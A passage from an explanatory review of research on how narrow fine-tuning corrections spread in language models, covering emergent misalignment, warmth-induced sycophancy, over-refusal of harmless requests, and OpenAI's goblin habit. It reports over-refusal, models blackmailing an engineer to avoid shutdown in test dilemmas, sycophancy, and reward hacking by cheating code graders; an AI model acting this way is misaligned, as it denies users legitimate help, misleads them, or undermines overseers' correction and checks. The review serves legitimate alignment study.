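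Researchers have also found signs of such characters in a model's internal activity. Marks and colleagues report that *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger in the misaligned versions. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Artificially strengthening it made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. However, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to portray distinct characters, as well as shift it from one to another.

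These experiments trained models to do something bad, whereas overcorrection starts with training meant to improve a model. The experiments show that the effects of narrow training can spread widely, but they don't show that the effects of well-meant corrections spread in the same way.

### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effects of making models sound warmer, a change a company might well want to make. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model up to GPT-4o, and tested them on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

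The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief and 12.1 when the user also expressed emotion. Yet GPT-4o had been told to preserve factual accuracy in the rewriting, and the corrections concerned only tone.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. This is strong evidence that the amount of feedback did not cause the warm models' errors, because both versions used the same conversations and, for the open-weight models, the same training settings. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest kept their scores on tests of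 general knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not damaged their abilities in general. However, the two styles may differ in more than warmth, and being direct could itself improve accuracy.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer one possible explanation: people who want to seem warm often soften unpleasant truths, so a model that has learned from human writing may associate warmth with agreement. Another is that human raters rewarded warmth over correctness during the models' earlier training, as the reward view would suggest. Either way, the link probably existed before the warmth training, because instructing the models to be warm in a system prompt, which changes no weights, produced a similar but smaller and less consistent loss of accuracy.

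Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to manipulate into producing harmful content. They ask whether the cause is empathy itself or the way researchers build the training data. Their remedy is to train on examples that pair disagreeable users with warm, calming replies, which separates a warm manner from giving in. If warmth training makes models easier to manipulate because its examples rarely show warm disagreement, adding examples that do should help, whether or not the model has inferred a character.

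### Giving reasons with the correction

If a correction spreads through the character it implies, adding reasons should change how it spreads. Anthropic tested this after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it took the bait in three such tests:

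| Added training data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Conversations giving users ethical advice (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The first set contained about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations much like the tests, but it helped only a little. To add reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues generated replies with a system prompt that encouraged ethical reflection, then removed that prompt before training. The action was right in both sets, so the further improvement came from the added reasoning. Results were similar when they cut every set to 8,000 conversations, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

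The advice conversations differed more from the tests because the model only advised a user facing a dilemma, instead of having to act itself. Training on them still worked as well as training on the larger set of dilemmas, with 28 times fewer tokens, and led to better behaviour on a broader assessment. The quality of the replies was essential. In the last step of producing the data, Claude checked each reply against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without that step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, barely better than with no added training.

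Kutasov and colleagues think the advice data worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers, but they say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work. The tests also measure misbehaviour, not needless caution, so a model could score low and still be overcorrected.

Li and colleagues separated behaviour from the reasons for it more neatly with a method called model spec midtraining, as The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports. Between general pre-training and fine-tuning, the model trains on memos, blog posts and other documents that explain its intended values. In one experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on identical statements of preference about cheese, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. The earlier documents had attributed these preferences to pro-American values for one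 copy and to affordability for the other. After fine-tuning, the first copy leaned towards pro-American positions on policy, and the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion.

Both copies received the same corrections, so only the earlier explanations can account for the difference. To produce the effect, the documents had to explain the preferences as a consequence of the values, since mentioning the two together was not enough.

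In tests of blackmail and similar misconduct, midtraining lowered the average rate of misaligned actions from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B. With deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, the rates were 14% and 48%, respectively. Explained values also worked better than rules alone, which the models sometimes reinterpreted to justify harm, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule forbade.

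Whether these effects last is less certain. Li and colleagues did not test whether they persist after reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution did persist, but *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites other work in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear after a model was trained to reason.

### When the spread helps

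A correction that generalizes beyond its examples can also be useful. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a small Mistral model that they had trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe replies to more than 90% of harmful prompts. They fine-tuned it on 500 helpful replies and 500 safe replies to harmful prompts. In the narrow versions, the harmful prompts were either all about harassment or all about illegal acts. The researchers removed harassment prompts that also involved weapons, and prompts about illegal acts that also involved misinformation.

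Every narrow model became safer, both in general and in the category removed from its training data. Even the worst of them gave harmful replies about 56 percentage points less often than the original model.

This looks like the same process that causes over-refusal. Refusals spread from harassment to weapons, and this counts as an improvement because the weapons requests were harmful too. The safety benchmark contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also do well on it. The 500 helpful examples make that less likely, but the model may still have begun to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

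A second test measured character more directly. Del Pinal and colleagues wrote the safe replies under four constitutions, based on consequences, duties, virtues or obedience to humans. They asked the trained models whether they would endorse 360 statements about ethics. Models trained on consequence-based replies leaned towards utilitarian statements and away from those about duty, and models trained on duty-based replies did the opposite. This held even after narrow training. The result for obedience was less clear, partly because the broadly trained model hedged so much.

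If training had only brought out a generic good assistant, the models should not have diverged in this way. But the training replies may have contained some of the vocabulary of the models' constitutions, and a model that has seen many replies about outcomes might agree with statements about outcomes without having acquired a whole ethical character.

### Character and gradient similarity compared

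The character and gradient-similarity explanations are compatible, since all fine-tuning changes the weights through gradients. If a model represents a reckless speaker in much the same way in medicine and in finance, the term $K$ will be large for the two kinds of prompt, and training on reckless medical advice will also affect the model's financial advice. The character view is useful only if it predicts the spread of a correction more accurately than similarity of topic or wording does.

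In some experiments, a model does read corrections as evidence of its character. The insecure-code control, the cheese experiment and the ethical-advice conversations all had results that a comparison of topics would miss. Marks and colleagues add a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

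These results still don't rule out an explanation based on measured gradients. Li and colleagues' documents had changed the two copies' weights before the cheese training began, so the same examples could have had different gradients in each. The ethical reasoning in Kutasov and colleagues' data may resemble what a model writes when it thinks through a dilemma in a test. If it does, the resemblance could explain, without reference to character, why training on one affects the other.

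Nadaf looked for the link inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he gave the model identical replies after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one. He used the differences in activations to find a small set of directions that represent character. Blocking these directions during training on bad advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the character directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

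So this model already had something like a reckless character for the training to bring out. But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the intervention may have prevented more than the spread. Nadaf also tried removing the directions from the gradients instead of the activations, which had no effect. The two results are hard to compare because the experiments trained different sets of weights.

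His measurements also show that, at the first training step, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code presented as educational, so the implied intention already affected the gradient. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that the two had in common, and ordinary chat data pushed harder than the insecure code did. After full training, the models trained on educational code gave more misaligned answers (4.5–8.0%) than those trained on insecure code (1.8–5.2%). In this model, at least, the control that best supports the character view did not have the expected effect on behaviour.

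Other results fit both accounts equally well. Refusals could spread from harassment to weapons because a conscientious character would refuse both, or because the two kinds of prompt affect the same weights. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less in one test when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. That could reflect Claude's character, or just the prompt's similarity to earlier safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used models' activations before the harmful training to predict how badly the models would answer particular questions after it. They also found that training shifted the activations for training and test prompts in overlapping directions, which would follow from either account.

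Two studies from October 2026 tested prediction on a larger scale. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four base models on 49 separate values drawn from Anthropic's constitution and measured the effect of each on 66 values. Similarity between written descriptions of the values predicted almost none of these effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05 (1 would be perfect). The best methods based on the models' activations reached 0.45. They included both persona vectors, which compare activations for replies that support and oppose a value, and gradient directions, which estimate how training on such replies would push the activations. The results favour predictions based on activations over those based on descriptions, but they don't show that explanations based on character predict better than those based on gradients.

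Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened 24 traits one at a time in three models and tracked the changes in the others. Several kinds of information predicted how SFT on one trait would affect the rest:

| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation with the actual changes |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
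| Average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
| Best forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Training on data with no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |

Correlations between human traits predict some of the effects of fine-tuning, as the character view requires. The average effect of training on other traits predicts much more, even though it ignores which trait the developer meant to strengthen. In Qwen3.5-9B, this general drift was back towards the base model, so one explanation is that almost any fine-tuning undoes part of the earlier training. A developer could easily mistake this loss for the effect of a particular correction.

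Training on cooperation also made models show less concern for users and comply more with harmful requests, whereas in people cooperation goes with concern for others. The same trait also spread differently under reinforcement learning than under SFT, which character alone doesn't explain. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive". They ran each combination only once, and their examples inevitably showed several traits at once, so some of the spread may come from the data.

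The character view has trouble explaining over-refusal. A kind and sensible assistant would refuse to help a burglar, so training on that refusal should not make a model much less helpful to anyone else. Yet models trained on correct refusals often reject harmless requests, including school maths problems in one of Xue and colleagues' experiments. Curt, repetitive refusals may imply a timid or unhelpful character, in which case refusals with careful explanations should do less damage. But even a timid assistant has no reason to refuse a maths problem. A learned habit of opening with an apology is a simpler explanation for that failure.

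## Whether the number of corrections or their content matters

The frequency view predicts that more corrections will cause more overcorrection, largely regardless of their content. If one-sided examples are the cause, the effect should depend on what the examples teach. If models refuse harmless requests because they have learned to open with an apology, the wording of the corrections should matter as well as the number. Several teams have tested these predictions on refusals by changing either the number of corrections or their content while keeping the other the same.

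### Adding more refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) varied the number of safety examples used in fine-tuning. They trained LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, on the same 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples, with the same training settings each time. Each safety example paired a harmful request from an Anthropic dataset with a reply by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal.

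A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made the model much safer. Without any safety examples, 44 of its first 50 replies to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 examples and was much lower by 500 to 1,000. But over-refusal, measured on 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, also rose with the number of examples. With 2,000, the model was needlessly cautious on more than half of these prompts. The second thousand examples therefore increased over-refusal in a model that was already much safer. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

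This shows that quantity matters, but it doesn't establish which of the two views is right, because all the added examples were one-sided in the same way. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few examples like those in XSTest. As the number of safety examples rose, their share of the training data also rose, from 0.5% to 9%.

The experiments also varied the content of the corrections, with the harmful training prompts phrased either as questions ("How do I break into a house?") or as instructions to write a guide to breaking in. Models trained on the questions obeyed unsafe instructions more often than models trained on the instructions.

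### The same corrections with different wording

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, kept the number fixed and changed the replies. They started from the safety examples of Bianchi and colleagues, where about nine replies in ten open with a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") and go on to give reasons. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and edited only the replies to the harmful requests. The table shows the share of harmless look-alikes that each model then answered, on two tests combined:

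| Training replies to harmful requests | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 40% | 52% | 48% | 47% |
| Stock refusal only | 46% | 55% | 54% | 42% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 56% | 60% | 55% | 63% |
| Reasons only | 65% | 76% | 68% | 71% |
| Reasons only, cut to one sentence | 69% | 72% | 66% | 74% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 45% | 52% | 55% | 65% |

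A model trained only on reasons still effectively refuses harmful requests. When asked how to blow up a house, it replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous. It gave instructions for blowing up a balloon, while the model trained on the usual replies apologised when asked the same question.

Moving the stock refusal from the start of the reply to the end raised the share of look-alikes answered by 7 to 16 percentage points. The requests, their number and nearly all the words were the same, so the frequency of correction can't explain the difference.

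The length of the replies, which determines how many tokens receive feedback, can't explain the over-refusal either. The full replies averaged 457 characters and the stock refusals 89, yet both led to a lot of over-refusal. Reasons cut to a single sentence of about 98 characters worked as well as the full reasons.

The last row of the table suggests that any fixed opening causes part of the problem. "Thank you for asking!" is not a refusal, but putting it before every set of reasons removed most of the benefit in Llama and Mistral, though it removed much less of it in Qwen. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised the share of look-alikes that Llama answered from 40% to 55%, but made no difference to Gemma. Kim and Kim conclude that a model comes to associate a repeated opening with risky-sounding words. The first token of replies to harmless look-alikes was also much more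 predictable after training on full replies (an entropy of 0.25) than after training on reasons alone (0.84).

They tested this association by adding the stock refusal only to the roughly 51 training replies whose requests contained a chosen word, such as "steal" or "shoot". Llama then answered fewer harmless questions containing that word, down from 88% to 72% for "shoot" and from 64% to 52% for "steal". The share of questions about money that it answered also fell, from 60% to 42%, even when the stock refusal was attached to one of the other four words.

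Reasons also worked better when they mentioned the specific request. "Counterfeiting money is illegal" led to 9 to 15 points less over-refusal than "this kind of behaviour is illegal", depending on the model.

Training on reasons alone made the models only slightly less safe. On one set of malicious requests, those models complied 3–6% of the time, compared with 0–3% for models trained on full replies. When GPT-5.1, rather than Llama-3.3-70B, judged the replies, the models trained on reasons alone complied at most 2% of the time. Disguised requests tricked both groups about equally often. Qwen scored lower on school maths after training on reasons alone (69%) than after training on full replies (76%), but Gemma scored higher.

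The size of the benefit is less certain, because the judge counted a reply to a harmless question as a refusal if it contained any apology or disclaimer, even if it went on to help. Models trained to apologise would score badly under this rule even when they gave the requested information. Human raters broadly agreed with the judge, but they used similarly strict criteria and rated only the outputs of a model trained on reasons alone.

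In another experiment, Kim and Kim did no training and instead put three safety examples and two ordinary ones in a base model's prompt. Llama answered 83% of the look-alikes when the safety examples gave only reasons, and 59% when they also contained stock refusals. Wording alone can therefore make a large difference in over-refusal, even with only three safety examples.

### Eight times as many examples

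Kim and Kim also varied the number of safety examples within each kind of reply, from 256 to 2,048. These are the average shares of look-alikes answered across the four models:

| Safety examples | Stock refusal only | Stock refusal, then reasons | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 49% | 47% | 70% |
| 512 | 39% | 42% | 70% |
| 1,024 | 35% | 43% | 63% |
| 2,048 | 30% | 41% | 62% |

(The paper lists identical results for Llama and Qwen with 1,024 stock refusals, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

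Training on reasons alone caused the least over-refusal at every dataset size in all four models. With 256 examples, stock refusals alone caused less over-refusal than full replies in three of the four models, but with 2,048 examples they caused more in all four.

In the table's most informative comparison, models that received 2,048 corrections containing only reasons answered more look-alikes than models that received 256 corrections with a stock refusal. This held for all four models and both kinds of stock refusal. The larger set did less damage, despite having eight times as many corrections, because its corrections were better written. That is hard to explain if frequency is the main cause of overcorrection.

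Still, the number of corrections had a large effect when the corrections were bad. With 256 stock refusals, Llama answered 46% of look-alikes and complied with 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. With 2,048, it answered 18% of look-alikes and complied with 1% of the harmful requests. The extra corrections improved safety very little, since there was little left to gain, but greatly increased over-refusal.

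When the corrections included reasons but no contrast examples, adding more of them still lowered the share of look-alikes answered by 10 points in Mistral, 9 in Gemma and 15 in Qwen, though Llama stayed level. The frequency view predicts such a decline, but so does the view that one-sided examples cause overcorrection, because without contrast examples the sets became more lopsided as they grew.

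### Putting reasons before the refusal

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, kept the stock refusal but put a short reflection on the request in front of it. They fine-tuned 15 base models, with between 2 and 70 billion weights, on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests. The numbers stayed fixed, and only the reflection varied. Averaged over the 15 models, the results were:

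| Replies to harmful requests | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered | Unsafe replies to harmful XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 74% | 51% | 3.2% |
| Reflection by the model itself, then refusal | 85% | 60% | 4.7% |
| Reflection by GPT-4, then refusal | 91% | 65% | 4.2% |

Every model refused fewer of XSTest's safe prompts with either kind of reflection. Llama-2-70B improved the most, answering 64% of the safe prompts without reflection and 96% with GPT-4's reflection. The models also became slightly less safe on average.

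Using Llama-2-7B, Si and colleagues then varied the share of the 200 safety examples that contained a reflection, from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps. These examples, which served as the corrections, made up 10% of the training data throughout. Over-refusal fell as more of them included a reflection, while safety and general knowledge stayed about the same. With no reflections, the model refused to explain how to kill a Python process. With reflections in half of the examples, it advised against killing the process and suggested restarting the computer. With reflections in all of them, it recognized that the question was about programming and answered it.

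Part of the improvement may come from the model reasoning before it answers, rather than from what it learned about refusing. A model trained this way writes out its reasoning about a risky-sounding request before deciding whether to refuse, which gives it a chance to recognize that the request is harmless. Si and colleagues found that instructing existing chat models to explain the question first also helped, raising the share of safe XSTest prompts that Llama-2-7B answered from 84% to 94%. However, Kim and Kim found that adding "Let's think step by step" made little difference to their fine-tuned models, so a general instruction to reason doesn't always undo what a model learned from the replies it was trained on.

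### When more safety data makes a model less safe

Developers also use safety examples to protect a model while they train it for something else. Fine-tuning a chat model on school maths, for example, can weaken its refusals even though the maths problems are harmless. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three chat models on seven such tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. With that ratio fixed, they changed where the safety examples came from and how they chose them. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply:

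| Safety examples added | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% | 79% |
| Random, from BeaverTails | 59% | 50% | 88% |
| Selected, from BeaverTails | 14% | 12% | 62% |
| Random, from Aegis | 8% | 14% | 38% |
| Selected, from Aegis | 4% | 5% | 30% |

BeaverTails and Aegis are both public safety datasets, but adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than adding nothing. Some of its replies go along with the harmful request, so these corrections push the model toward unsafe behavior. For instance, one reply to a question about slipping an insect into someone's food suggests how to get a friend to eat one.

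Zhang and colleagues first kept only harmful requests paired with refusals, then used the model's activations to rank these by how much more strongly the reference reply refused than the model's own reply did. Much of the benefit on BeaverTails probably came from the first step. A simpler method that also kept only refusals, and balanced them across topics, brought Llama down from 59% to 28% without the ranking.

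The ranking gives priority to requests that the model currently gets wrong, and a separate test supports this choice. Zhang and colleagues paired every harmful request with the same refusal sentence and trained models on either requests they had already refused or requests they had answered. Training on the answered requests made all three models safer than training on the refused ones. However, the comparison covered only unsafe replies, so it is still unknown whether correcting real faults also causes less over-refusal than repeating unneeded corrections.

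Zhang and colleagues also varied the proportion of safety data, but only on the maths task. More BeaverTails data made the models less safe, as one would expect from bad examples. A small amount of Aegis data made them much safer, but adding more sometimes increased unsafe replies again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted to the limited range of risks in the examples, though they did not test this. Over-refusal on XSTest generally rose as safety improved. Better data can therefore make each correction more effective, but it doesn't remove the trade-off between safety and over-refusal.

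### Judging the answer instead of the request

The experiments described so far changed the target replies in SFT. OpenAI made a related change to reinforcement learning when it developed GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company had traditionally trained models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse outright. This works for openly malicious requests but not when the intent is unclear. OpenAI gives the example of someone asking for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, who might be planning a celebration or building explosives.

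The new method, safe-completion training, focuses on the safety of the reply instead. The model first learns through SFT to reason about the company's safety policies. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe replies in proportion to the severity of the harm and rewards safe replies for being helpful. Help can be indirect, such as a safer alternative, so a model can earn reward on a risky request by giving general information without the dangerous details.

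Suppose a model responds to the fireworks question with a refusal 30% of the time, a safe general explanation 40% of the time and dangerous detail 30% of the time. A developer who classes the request as harmful gives refusals a reward of 1 and everything else 0. Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty and $\beta = 0.25$, the model then refuses 96% of the time. If the reward is instead 0.2 for a refusal, 0.8 for the safe explanation and −1 for the dangerous detail, the model gives the safe explanation 94% of the time and the dangerous detail less than 0.1% of the time. The developer could score the same number of replies in both cases, but only the second reward distinguishes a safe answer from a dangerous one.

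OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was safer than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. Its remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful overall. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, much of the added helpfulness came from replacing refusals with safe alternatives and partial answers. This suggests that GPT-5 over-refused less, but measured helpfulness also rises when a model gives a more useful partial answer to a request it shouldn't fully satisfy.

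GPT-5 and o3 differ in far more than their safety training, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the method. OpenAI also found the improvements in controlled experiments, which are stronger evidence. But the new method changes both what the model learns to write and how that writing is scored, so its success doesn't show how much each change contributes.

Some researchers would rather improve refusals than replace them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model's activations so that its refusals include an explanation and constructive alternatives, without changing which requests it refuses.

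### Number, share and training time

Together, these experiments show that the number of corrections matters when their content stays the same, and that changing the content can have a larger effect than changing the number eightfold. It is less clear why the number matters. When Kim and Kim went from 256 to 2,048 safety examples, the share of safety data also rose from 20% to 67%. Training took longer too, with weight updates rising from 200 to 480, because they made ten passes through a larger set. Any of these three changes could explain the increase in over-refusal. In the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, training time is an unlikely explanation, because even 2,000 extra examples lengthened each pass by only a tenth.

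Comparing two of the studies suggests that the number of safety examples matters even when their share of the training data is nearly constant. Si and colleagues also trained the original LLaMA 7B on 2,000 examples, 200 of them refusals, and it refused 31% of safe XSTest prompts. Bianchi and colleagues' largest set had about the same share of safety examples but ten times as many, and over-refusal was above 50%. Both teams took their harmful requests from the same Anthropic dataset and their ordinary instructions from Alpaca. But they used different training settings, different versions of XSTest and different ways of counting refusals, so the comparison is only suggestive.

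None of these studies was designed to raise the number of corrections while keeping their share of the training data and the number of weight updates fixed. A developer could do this by increasing the safety data and the ordinary data by the same factor and making fewer passes through them.

The studies also did not vary both the number of refusals and the number of contrast examples. An experiment that did might train models on 256 or 2,048 refusals, each with no contrast examples or with an equal number of them, and repeat all four conditions with stock refusals and with reasons alone. The frequency view predicts the most overcorrection in the models trained on 2,048 of each. If one-sidedness is the cause, those models should overcorrect much less than models trained on 2,048 refusals alone, and perhaps less than models trained on 256.

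## When a narrow correction stays narrow

A correction can change replies that were fine, but it can also fix only the cases in the training set and leave the fault everywhere else. Recent evidence suggests that several factors affect how far the change spreads: how distinctive the training context is, which features it shares with other situations, whether the model is later trained on its own outputs, and how many corrections are made in a row.

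### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward whose effects spread well beyond its target. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't look alarming until GPT-5.4, when these words became even more common and staff traced many of the mentions to an optional personality called Nerdy. Its system prompt called for an enthusiastic mentor who spoke playfully. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

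The system prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with either word higher. OpenAI had meant this reward to encourage a playful style, and creature metaphors happened to score well under it.

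OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. For example, if they had tripled from 3% to 9% of Nerdy replies, they would have tripled from about 0.04% to 0.12% of other replies. For rare behaviours, equal proportional growth means nearly equal growth in log-odds, which would correspond to a similarity close to 1 in the earlier worked example about refusals. The prompt therefore affected how often the habit appeared but did little to limit the learning to Nerdy replies.

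GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Developers often train models on outputs from earlier ones, and some of the rewarded outputs probably entered later training data this way. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, along with suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Imitation alone should reproduce a habit at roughly the rate found in the data, so reusing outputs better explains why the habit persisted than why it became more common. An increase would also require something that favours outputs containing the habit, such as a reward or the way developers select examples.

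OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. When employees noticed that GPT-5.5 often mentioned goblins in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the company added an instruction against them to the developer prompt. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command that launches Codex without the instruction.

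The case shows that a reward can affect behavior beyond the prompt it came with, but it doesn't show how much of the later increase came from the reward and how much from reuse. OpenAI tracked the habit through training but did not retrain a model with only one of the two causes removed. The 2.5% figure is Nerdy's share of responses to users, not of the training data, so it doesn't show that a small amount of feedback was enough.

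### How distinctive the training prompt is

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when a habit appears outside the context it was trained in. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to mention goblins, reason more briefly, be sycophantic, or reward hack, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They trained each model on each habit under each of 15 system prompts, making 120 models, and then tested every one under other prompts. They measured narrowness as the rate of the habit under the training prompt minus its average rate under the others.

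One proposed explanation is that a model has a default persona, the assistant it plays when there is no system prompt, which also influences its behaviour under every other prompt. On this account, if a training prompt makes the model act much like the default, training changes the default too, and the trained habit appears under every prompt. If the prompt makes the model play a very different character, training mostly changes that character.

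To test this, Zhao and colleagues measured the distance between personas before any training. They gave each model 10,000 web texts under every system prompt, averaged the activations at the last input token, and compared each average with the one for no system prompt. Habits learned under prompts further from this default spread less, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. The correlation varied between habits, so the distance helps rank prompts but doesn't predict how far a particular habit will spread.

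To locate the habits inside the models, they also ran a fine-tuned model with its activations for certain tokens, at one layer, replaced by those of the model before fine-tuning. Narrow habits tended to weaken more when they restored the tokens of the system prompt and the opening of the user's turn, and broad habits when they restored the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Those tokens are the same in every conversation, which would explain why a habit that depends on them appears everywhere.

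Earlier training can also make a later habit spread more widely. After a first round of training on goblins with no system prompt, the narrowness of sycophancy learned under other prompts fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. In another test, the first round taught a model with a "Playful Mentor" prompt to reply to ordinary web text as it would without one. Reward hacking learned later under that prompt spread completely, and its narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero. This supports the theory, but imitating other personas also made later habits broader. A first round that involved neither the Playful Mentor nor the default still lowered the narrowness of sycophancy from 26.0 to 16.9 points. Some of the broadening may therefore come from extra training of any kind.

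Without that first round, goblins learned under the Playful Mentor prompt stayed mostly under that prompt, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. Narrowness here is a difference in percentage points, and by that measure ChatGPT's goblins would also have looked narrow, because they were heavily concentrated under one prompt. OpenAI noticed their spread because it tracked proportional growth, and because even a very low rate produces many goblins across all of ChatGPT's users.

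Zhao and colleagues use their theory to design a remedy, persona-preserving regularisation. While the model trains under one prompt $s$, a KL penalty holds its replies without a system prompt close to those of the original model:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi(y \mid s, x)] + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right].$$

The usual penalty in RLHF acts on the prompts that the model is practising on, where the developer wants it to change. This one acts where the developer wants it to stay the same. Zhao and colleagues tested it on habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant", which otherwise spread widely:

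| Model and habit | Standard training: same prompt | Standard training: other prompts | With the penalty: same prompt | With the penalty: other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56% | 39% | 61% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60% | 51% | 64% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69% | 70% | 74% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 88% | 87% | 87% | 25% |

Mixing in the original model's own replies without a system prompt worked about as well. These replies are contrast examples that vary the context instead of the request, so the result fits the view that one-sided examples cause the spillover.

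The new penalty also worked in reinforcement learning, though not quite as the theory predicts. Qwen3-4B was trained on coding problems with a grader it could cheat. After standard training, it cheated in 42–55% of replies, even under a prompt that forbade cheating. With the new penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2%, and its accuracy was 43–45%. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but accuracy was only 39–42%, close to that of the untrained model. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the new penalty's advantage in accuracy is uncertain. If the new penalty only confined a habit to the training prompt, the model should still have cheated under that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to discover how to cheat, so training had no cheating to reinforce.

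A developer could use such a penalty to keep an optional personality from affecting the rest of a product. Over-refusal is harder to confine this way, because the model should refuse dangerous requests under every system prompt. The model has to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that resemble them, so the penalty would have to apply to the harmless ones.

### Habits in the tokens that every conversation shares

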